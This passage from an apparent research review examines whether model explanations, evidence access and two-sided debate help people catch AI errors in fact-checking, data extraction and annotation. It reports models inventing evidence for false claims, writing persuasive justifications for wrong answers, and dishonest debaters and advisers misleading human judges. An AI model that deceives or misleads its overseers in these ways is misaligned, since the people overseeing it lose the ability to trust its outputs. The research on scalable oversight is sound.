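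The tie in overall accuracy also depends on how often ChatGPT was right, which was on about 78% of the claims. People were eight points more accurate with its explanations than with the paragraphs when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations would therefore give higher overall accuracy than the paragraphs only if the model were right more than about 70% of the time (19/27). Someone who copied ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, higher than people scored with either its explanations or the paragraphs.

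Seeing arguments on both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong (p = 0.009), and lowered it from 87% to 73% on the ones it had got right (p = 0.008). People now had to choose between two sides instead of following a single verdict. In about 42% of their comments, they said they had chosen the more convincing side. This works only when the truth is easier to argue for, and sometimes it wasn't. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager (he ranks fifth), ChatGPT invented evidence, and some people believed it. In another 27% of comments, people noticed that both texts supported the same side because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other. That was a useful clue, but a more capable model might argue for both sides successfully. People were not significantly more accurate with the two-sided text than with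 the paragraphs on either set of claims.

On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, adding the paragraphs to the one-sided explanation raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), although Si and colleagues say in their introduction that adding the paragraphs significantly reduced over-reliance. People who had both were also 11 percentage points less accurate on these claims than people who had only the paragraphs, though with 16 people in each group that could also be chance. Those with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the paragraphs. When they overruled a wrong explanation, they mostly credited the paragraphs, while people who had only the explanation most often relied on noticing a contradiction in it.

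Some of the mistakes came from missing evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed, and ChatGPT was right about only 67.6% of those, compared with 80.4% of the rest. Readers who checked ChatGPT against the same paragraphs would lack the same evidence. This may be why even people who had the paragraphs were right about only 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

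### Checking what a model extracted from an article

That study used ChatGPT explanations from 2023. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model and a more practical task, in which people checked a table of facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Researchers use such tables for systematic reviews, and lawyers use them to go through large sets of files.

The 162 participants checked 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the table gave the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, had extracted all of these correctly, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong answers, which made up about 30% of those each person saw. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs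 that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by the same model, which was given the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

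The differences in overall accuracy are not significant (p = 0.08), but accuracy on the wrong answers differed sharply (p < 0.001). The last two rows of the table follow from the rows above them. With 30% wrong answers, and with H and F again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept,

accuracy = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)

all answers accepted = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only F. The results are approximate because the share of wrong answers averaged 30% and the researchers excluded some responses.

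People who read the explanations missed about 60% of the errors, more than twice as many as people who had the article. They also accepted nearly every right answer, so the overall score shows little of this harm. Balanced accuracy shows it more clearly. It was about 82% with the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation. But d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, which suggests that the explanations mainly made people more lenient, although d′ is unreliable when people accept nearly all the right answers. If the extraction model had been right more than about 82% of the time, people who read its explanations would have had higher overall accuracy than people who had the article, while still missing most of its errors.

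The paragraphs had the opposite effect. The search used the answer's words, so when the answer was invented, the paragraphs probably had little to do with it, and people rejected it. They also rejected about 16% of the right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain everything needed to confirm a summary of the main finding or a list of threats. For someone compiling a dataset, accepting a wrong answer leaves an error in the data, whereas a right answer that was rejected usually only has to be checked again.

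Irons and colleagues analyzed short answers, such as the location, separately from lists and summaries. For short answers, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. Unlike a place name, a summary can be partly right, and checking it means reading more.

The wording of the task may have made things worse. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether the answer was correct, but they had told the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Most of the time, though, participants were reading an argument for the answer that they believed was a second opinion, so accepting the answer was often reasonable. People with explanations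 also trusted the extraction AI more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for people with the article, although they rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the other groups rated their texts.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and a certainty score from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. The model was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could all click to open the two documents the model had used.

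One group saw only the verdict and the score. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's certainty or doubt. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model rated this false, with 31% certainty. The reasons for the verdict quoted a sentence from one of the documents, which readers could open to find it. According to that sentence, a windmill on a good site could take three years or less to generate the energy used to build it.

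| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the study by Kim and colleagues, where people accepted fewer wrong answers when sources were cited, they followed links in only about a quarter of cases. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the claim, which probably explains much of this difference.

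Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong predictions, and d′ was about 1 in every group. Each rate in the table is based on about 280 decisions, so the study could have missed an increase of as much as 12 points in the use of wrong predictions when people saw reasons for the verdict. The result rules out an effect as large as the one Irons and colleagues found, but not a moderate one.

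Some participants used the explanations to find faults. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others found the reasons for doubt contradictory and confusing. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more (r = 0.26) and the documents less (r = −0.29).

### Why the two 2026 results differ

The most obvious difference is access to the evidence. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the explanation group couldn't open the article, so they could check the explanation only for consistency and against what they already knew. That experiment compared having an explanation with having the evidence, while Warren and colleagues compared having the evidence with having both. An explanation given alongside the evidence can work like the path in Fok and Weld's maze, because it shows the reader where to look and she can then check for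 herself.

Participants in the two studies also had different decisions to make. In the vetting study, people marked each answer correct or incorrect. In the fact-checking study, they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Warren and colleagues had first asked whether each claim was true or false, but in trial sessions people read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People who were unsure could now ask for more research without losing money, because pay was flat. This option probably reduced the use of wrong predictions in every group, and it may have limited how much explanations could increase that use. Participants in the fact-checking study also saw how certain the model was, and used its predictions 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. Those in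 the vetting study did not see a certainty score.

Access to the evidence may not be enough. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw both the paragraphs and an explanation citing them still accepted 57% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Their evidence was harder to use, because it ran to nearly 1,900 words per claim and sometimes lacked the decisive fact, and the claims were written to deceive. They also had to answer true or false, so someone who was still unsure after reading ten paragraphs had little besides ChatGPT's verdict to base an answer on. Participants in the fact-checking study who were unsure could decline to use the prediction.

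## Whether explanations make raters agree, and whether they agree on the truth

People who label data or grade a model's output often have no answer key, so they can't measure accuracy. Instead, they have several raters judge each item and treat agreement as a sign that the verdicts are correct. This works best when raters make their mistakes independently. If raters all read the same explanation, they may all make the same mistake.

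### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one rater accepts a share a of the answers and the other accepts a share b, then

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

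In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), teachers who marked students' short answers right or wrong agreed on 87% of them. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.74 (the paper gives 0.75, probably calculated from unrounded figures).

Chance agreement is higher when both raters accept most of the answers, or reject most of them. Kappa then falls, even if the raters agree just as often:

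| Share of answers each rater accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa if they agree on 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.28 |

Explanations often make people accept more answers. Irons and colleagues found that people accepted 71.5% of answers with the full article and 86.5% with a model's explanation. Two people accepting answers at random would agree on 59.2% of them at the first rate and 76.6% at the second, so leniency alone could raise percent agreement by about 17 points.

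Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by taking the share of rater pairs that agree on each item and averaging it over all items. It estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group gives each verdict. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can handle missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it treats ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 and often split between 1 and 2, so Fleiss' kappa was lower than alpha. Alpha is also lower when most verdicts fall in one category. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that coders looking for negative campaigning in 100 texts agreed 98.7%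 of the time but had an alpha of 0.869, which implies that chance agreement was about 90%.

Looser measures can make agreement look much better than it is. For example, at least two of three people will always agree on a yes-or-no question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts chose the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but alpha was only 0.34.

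By convention, a kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement, and an alpha between 0.67 and 0.80 is enough for provisional conclusions, according to *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023). But both statistics measure only how much raters agree, so even a high value doesn't show that the raters are right.

### What happens when raters share their errors

Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right, and that two raters each judge 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are correct or both are mistaken:

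agreement = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Each accepts half of the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.04.

Suppose both raters now read the same explanations and follow them on 80 of the answers. This leads them to the correct verdict on 48 and the wrong verdict on 32, in the same proportions whether the answer is right or wrong. They judge the other 20 as before.

agreement = 80% + 20% × 0.52 = 90.4%

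kappa = (0.904 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81

accuracy = 48% + 20% × 0.6 = 60%

Kappa has risen from almost zero to a level most researchers would call excellent, but the raters are no more accurate than before. Accuracy would have been 76% if the explanations had led them to the correct verdict on 64 of the 80 answers, and 28% if they had done so on only 16, but kappa would have been 0.81 in both cases.

We can learn more about raters' accuracy from low agreement than from high agreement. When two raters disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be mistaken. Two raters who agree on 52% of answers therefore make at least 48 mistakes between them per 100 answers, so their average accuracy can't be above 76%. Perfect agreement wouldn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both raters could be wrong about every answer.

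Shared errors also remove most of the benefit of taking a majority vote:

| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 64.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% |

When raters all see the same explanations, adding more raters can improve the verdicts only on the 20 answers that people still judge for themselves. The majority will be wrong about the other 32 no matter how many raters there are.

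Explanations also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. Without explanations, all five raters agree on about 9 of the 100 answers, and about one in nine of those verdicts is wrong. With explanations, they agree on about 82, and 39% of those verdicts are wrong. An organization that asked an expert to review only the split verdicts would have far fewer answers to review, but it would miss about 32 errors instead of one.

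Real raters wouldn't all follow explanations on the same answers, so the effect would usually be smaller. Their errors aren't fully independent without explanations either. On surprising facts like those in the study by Kim and colleagues, most people make the same mistake, so a majority vote wouldn't help.

### Journalists' summaries and sentences picked by a model

An early fact-checking experiment, *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), measured both whether people agreed and whether they were right. It used claims from PolitiFact, an American website whose journalists write a long report on each claim and usually end it with a short justification of their rating. The reports averaged 904 words and the justifications 89 words.

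The researchers trained two versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to pick four sentences from the report as an explanation. One version learned only to pick sentences like those in the journalist's justification, and the other also learned to predict the rating. Journalists therefore wrote the sentences in the "model-generated" explanations, and the model only selected them. Sentences that gave away the rating had already been removed from the journalists' justifications.

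Annotators read an explanation and labeled the claim true or false, or said they didn't have enough information. Two annotators judged each explanation, and each annotator judged 80.

| | Journalist's justification | Model trained only to pick sentences | Model also trained to predict the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the correct label | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Agreed on the wrong label | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
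| Agreed that information was insufficient | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.269 | 0.399 | 0.345 |

Annotators disagreed most about the journalists' justifications, which surprised the researchers. But those were also the texts with which both annotators most often chose the correct label. Both were correct least often with the type of explanation that had the highest kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators.

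When annotators agreed about the models' selections, they often agreed that the text didn't say enough. If only agreement on "true" or "false" counts, the order reverses. Annotators agreed on one of those labels for 46.8% of the journalists' justifications, 35.0% of the first model's selections and 38.8% of the second's. The labels they agreed on were correct 86% of the time for the journalists' justifications, compared with 68% and 77% for the models' selections.

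The percentages are based on 77 justifications and 80 selections by each model, so some of the gaps could be chance. A simple test on the counts gives p = 0.39 for the difference in disagreement between the journalists' text and the first model's. The difference in agreement on the correct label is more convincing (p = 0.03), and the difference in "insufficient information" replies is clear (p = 0.002). The journalists' advantage over the second model in agreement on the correct label could be chance (p = 0.18).

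A good summary may also cause disagreement by including qualifications. PolitiFact's ratings have six levels, from "true" to "pants on fire", and annotators had to reduce them to two. One claim was that a member of Congress had the worst attendance in Wisconsin's delegation, having missed nearly 17% of votes in one quarter. The journalist confirmed the figure and accused the claimant of cherry-picking that quarter, but still rated the claim mostly true. Two careful readers could easily label the claim differently after reading that.

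With all six levels, however, annotators disagreed about 67.5% of the journalists' justifications, compared with 51.3% and 57.5% of the models' selections. They still agreed on the correct rating most often with the journalists' text, at 20.8%, compared with 13.8% and 16.3% with the models' selections.

Atanasova and colleagues had no group that labeled the claims without an explanation, so they couldn't show whether any of the texts increased agreement. Also, DistilBERT could only select sentences, whereas current models write their own arguments.

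A newer study found a large difference in agreement but hardly any in accuracy. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven computer science graduate students to read a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether its response would be safe. Those who first received 100 labeled examples had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 and were right 76% of the time, compared with 0.50 and 78% for those without examples. These accuracies may not reflect much skill, because up to 75% of the responses in the researchers' data were unsafe, and someone who always predicted "unsafe" might have scored about as well. Everyone read the reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether it helped.

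### Agreeing about the quality of an explanation

Raters can agree about an answer and still disagree about whether the explanation is good. Atanasova and colleagues also had three annotators rank the three texts for each of 40 claims. The journalist's justification came first on average for coverage, lack of redundancy and overall quality, but the annotators agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for redundancy and 0.32 for overall quality. For freedom from contradictions, alpha was −0.1, slightly less agreement than expected by chance. On that criterion, one annotator gave the journalist's justification an average rank of 2.18, while the others gave it 1.13 and 1.03.

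Raters can also choose different labels after noticing the same gap in an answer. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), people judged whether answers from question-answering systems were complete and wrote down their reasons. Their agreement on complete versus incomplete was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.328), but some people who chose different labels described the same details in their reasons. They disagreed about whether the gap mattered.

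*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a much larger set of ratings, from a forecasting tournament. It covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales that people had written for their forecasts of political and economic events. The raters were forecasters who had already forecast the same questions. They saw each rationale without the probability it supported, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting practice.

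Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33. When the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, 1–3 and 4–5, raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but average kappa was only 0.12. Chance agreement was therefore about 64%, probably because most ratings were in the same level.

Averaging over many raters produces a more stable score. Each rationale had about 11 ratings, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

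reliability = 11 × 0.33 / (1 + 10 × 0.33) = 0.84

A second panel of 11 similar people would therefore rank the rationales in much the same order. But the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy. It correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's word count, although longer rationales did not come with more accurate forecasts. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast in the researchers' analysis. So a large panel can agree closely on which explanations are best while mostly rewarding length and other features that have little to do with accuracy.

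Luck has a large effect on whether a single forecast turns out well, so even ideal ratings wouldn't correlate strongly with accuracy. Still, a score based on reasoning patterns that GPT-4o identified in the same rationales had a correlation of 0.23. People's ratings did better on a second set of forecasts, where raters judged how helpful each rationale was. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the pattern-based score's 0.16.

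### Annotators who see a model's reasons

Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, tested whether ChatGPT's explanations would help people agree on which Instagram posts were advertisements. Eleven volunteers labeled 200 posts. Seven worked without explanations and eight with them; four people were in both groups. Each explanation listed key words from the post, such as a brand name, and gave a brief reason why the post might or might not be sponsored. It didn't include ChatGPT's label but often made it obvious.

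Annotators agreed unanimously on about 46.5% of posts without explanations and 54.5% with them, and alpha rose by about 16% in relative terms. The group with explanations had one more member, which makes unanimity harder, so the comparison may understate the increase.

Annotators also agreed more with ChatGPT when they saw explanations. The majority label matched ChatGPT's on 85.5% of posts without explanations and 90.5% with them. Among the four people who labeled posts under both conditions, agreement with ChatGPT rose from 78.5% to 87.0%, while the share of posts they called sponsored barely changed (53.1% to 54.5%). So they had changed their minds about particular posts, mostly in ChatGPT's direction, and not just become more willing to call posts advertisements.

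Bertaglia and colleagues report in their abstract that explanations improved accuracy as well as agreement, but the evidence for the gain in accuracy is slight. They knew the correct answer for certain only for posts with an open disclosure such as #ad. Annotators recognized 90.62% of these posts without explanations and 93.75% with them, which corresponds to 29 and 30 out of 32. The researchers warn that annotators may agree because they are all applying the same wrong judgment, but add that following ChatGPT could improve the labels if ChatGPT is usually right.

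No study appears to have reported agreement between raters separately for no explanation, human-written explanations and model-written ones. Bertaglia and colleagues had no human-written explanations, and Atanasova and colleagues had no group without explanations. Zhu and colleagues compared people's verdicts with those of model raters, which doesn't measure whether people agree with each other. The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues included all three conditions, but we can't tell from its accuracy figures how often participants made the same mistakes. Researchers could still calculate agreement from its data, since each group of 20 gives 190 pairs of people to compare on every question.

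### Annotators who see only a model's labels

A model's label can have a large effect even when the model gives no reasons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, either as a list or already highlighted.

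A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw suggestions, whether or not the screen said the suggestions came from an AI. All five chose 8% of the themes without suggestions and 38% when the themes were already highlighted. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

GPT-4 looked better when it was judged against these labels. Researchers often score a model by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. The score runs from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked without suggestions, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. "Basing decisions on data" appeared as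 a motive in 4 of the 200 quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them.

Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that the annotators became less accurate. Models sometimes notice things that people miss. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes annotators who looked for signs of what kind of person was speaking. They missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was vegetarian, but the model noticed it.

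A model's suggestions influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. But people don't accept every suggestion. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong labels, including those on 99 unrelated tweets that it had labeled as comments on the pandemic measures or similar topics. One of these tweets was about a fashion model who wore a protective suit on a trip. Anyone who read it could see the error, but a wrong choice among 20 overlapping themes is harder to spot.

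*WhoSaidIt* showed annotators the model's output only after they had made a first judgment. The model therefore can't have influenced agreement between the first judgments, and annotators can still use its output to find what they missed. This takes more work, but comparing the two judgments shows which labels people changed after seeing the model's.

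## Arguments on both sides of an answer

A fluent model can write an explanation for any answer, so raters learn very little from the fact that an answer has one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. One remedy is to also show raters the case against the answer, so they can judge which argument is better.

### When a second side can help

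Suppose that arguments for right answers are more convincing than arguments for wrong ones by δ standard deviations on average. A rater who sees only the argument for the model's answer can then reach a d′ of δ. If she also sees an argument for the rival answer, she can compare the two. The gap between them averages δ in favour of the model's answer when it is right, and δ against it when it is wrong. If the two arguments vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of √2, so

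d′ with one argument = δ

d′ with two arguments = 2δ / √2 ≈ 1.41 × δ

If δ is 0.5 and half the answers are right, adding a second argument raises the best possible accuracy from 60% to 64%. If δ is 0, it stays at 50%. A second argument can therefore only amplify an advantage that right answers already have.

A rebuttal might help raters tell right answers from wrong ones if the flaw in a wrong argument is easier to see once somebody points it out. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, ChatGPT's own population figures contradicted its claim about Brazil, and an opponent could have pointed this out in a sentence. Raters must also be able to see that objections to right answers are wrong, but the hypothetical objections in Palod and colleagues' two-sided text were hard for a non-expert to dismiss.

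In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that debate rewards honesty as long as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also describes earlier debates about physics problems in which this condition failed. The dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that neither debater could say which step was wrong, even though both knew that one was.

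### Human-written arguments about short stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested human-written arguments for opposing answers. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the right option and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for their assigned options in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents each time a rater chose a right option they had defended, and 50 cents each time a rater chose a wrong option they had defended.

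The 194 raters had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw the quotations for both options, and in the third they saw both the quotations and the arguments. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. The paper shows overall accuracy only in a chart, but an appendix breaks it down by the researchers' reason for choosing each question's wrong option.

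| Why the wrong option was tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the full story found it the best decoy | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues interpret as little or no effect.

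Raters may have barely read the arguments. They took a median of 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 seconds with the quotations alone, although two full-length arguments would take most people about 40 seconds to read. In a survey of 91 raters, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. Raters also leaned slightly towards the longer argument, whether or not it was right.

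The researchers' main explanation was that the writers had worked separately, so neither pointed out the weaknesses in the other's argument. They doubted that the time limit was the cause, because pilot raters did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120.

Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side. One question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The right option is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The counter-argument to the wrong option is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This objection is decisive, but a rater would have to search the whole story to confirm it.

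Sixteen raters, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They chose the right option 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% when arguments were added, and 72.2% when counter-arguments were added too. The share of wrong choices rose from about 17% to just over 20%. When the researchers changed the payment so that abstaining was the better choice unless a rater was at least 75% sure, arguments barely changed the share of wrong choices. None of these effects was statistically significant.

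The researchers graded a sample of the arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10. Arguments for the right answer scored higher than arguments for the wrong one, so weak writing doesn't explain the result. However, the raters already had good evidence. Without any arguments, they were right about 81% of the time, excluding abstentions, so the arguments could add little.

### When raters know the model is usually right

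Parrish and colleagues didn't tell raters which option a model preferred. In practice, a person who checks a model's answer usually knows which answer the model gave and expects it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give that evidence more weight.

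In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model had been right on three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants read a model-written argument for each option before the conversation.

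| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People after two-sided arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who read the two-sided arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't, and neither group beat the model. But the arguments made people defer less to the model. Someone who began at 50–50 would have moved to about 83% confidence in the model's answer without the arguments, and to about 74% with them.

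People were significantly more accurate with the arguments when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001). The preprint shows the size of this gain only in a chart. Since a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, the four-point difference in overall accuracy would correspond to about 16 points on those answers if nothing changed on the others. Si and colleagues found a similar benefit on wrong answers but lower accuracy on right ones, while Recchia and colleagues report no such drop.

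This gain calls for caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis and people didn't always have to catch an error. In 20 of the 72 cases where someone got the question right despite the model's original mistake, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. The group with two-sided arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall (p = 0.006), probably because the model was right three times out of four, so people who doubted it were usually doubting a right answer.

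*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, treats this experiment as preliminary work and omits the gain on wrong answers, which the preprint mentions in its abstract. Both versions report the same overall accuracies. The preprint's introduction to the experiment names GPT-4 as the model, but its methods section and the published version name GPT-3.5. The gain on wrong answers is therefore more a lead for further research than an established result.

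### Online research that strengthened wrong beliefs

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and access to outside evidence. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the researchers told them that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

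This group was right 73% of the time and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after about 1,700 hours of research in total, people did no better than if they had copied its answers. In the first wave of participants, those with the research questions did slightly worse than the control group (p = 0.027). In the second wave, where the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

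Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 had suggested for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. Participants' notes suggest that this happened because many people treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support, although they were searching in specialist fields where they might not have recognised such evidence. One participant wrote that "no information which specifically disputed the answer" had turned up, and concluded that the AI must be correct.

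Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right goes up:

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

But for the 30% of wrong answers that research shows to be wrong, confidence should fall to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57% (0.7 × 81%). In the experiment it rose, so people were either missing the contrary evidence or giving it too little weight. The research still helped somewhat, because confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. The finding about wrong answers also depends on only 12 questions, some of which may have been especially misleading.

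### A second look at an earlier success

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more encouraging result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But in 399 attempts at factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who got a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6, p = 0.013), and people who sent no messages were the most accurate.

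The reanalysis suggests a simpler strategy. People may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer, and copied the model when they didn't. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies a model that gets 70% of the others right would score 79% without spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. As models improve, they will correctly answer nearly all the questions that people can, and the advantage from a person's own knowledge will disappear.

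The correlation doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories. They could rarely have known the answers in advance, so something else must explain why the model helped them there.

### Debates about a hidden story

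The best results for two-sided arguments come from experiments in which raters couldn't read the source at all. Michael and colleagues again used QuALITY stories, which only the debaters could read. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and raters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them in quotations that the software marked as genuine. The rater could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

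For comparison, some raters had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong option half the time and could write twice as much per turn. Raters were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with an adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter and revealed, on average, only 3.5% of the story.

Advisers who argued for the wrong option fooled raters 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes raters made with an adviser, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that raters got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, which was the most common problem.

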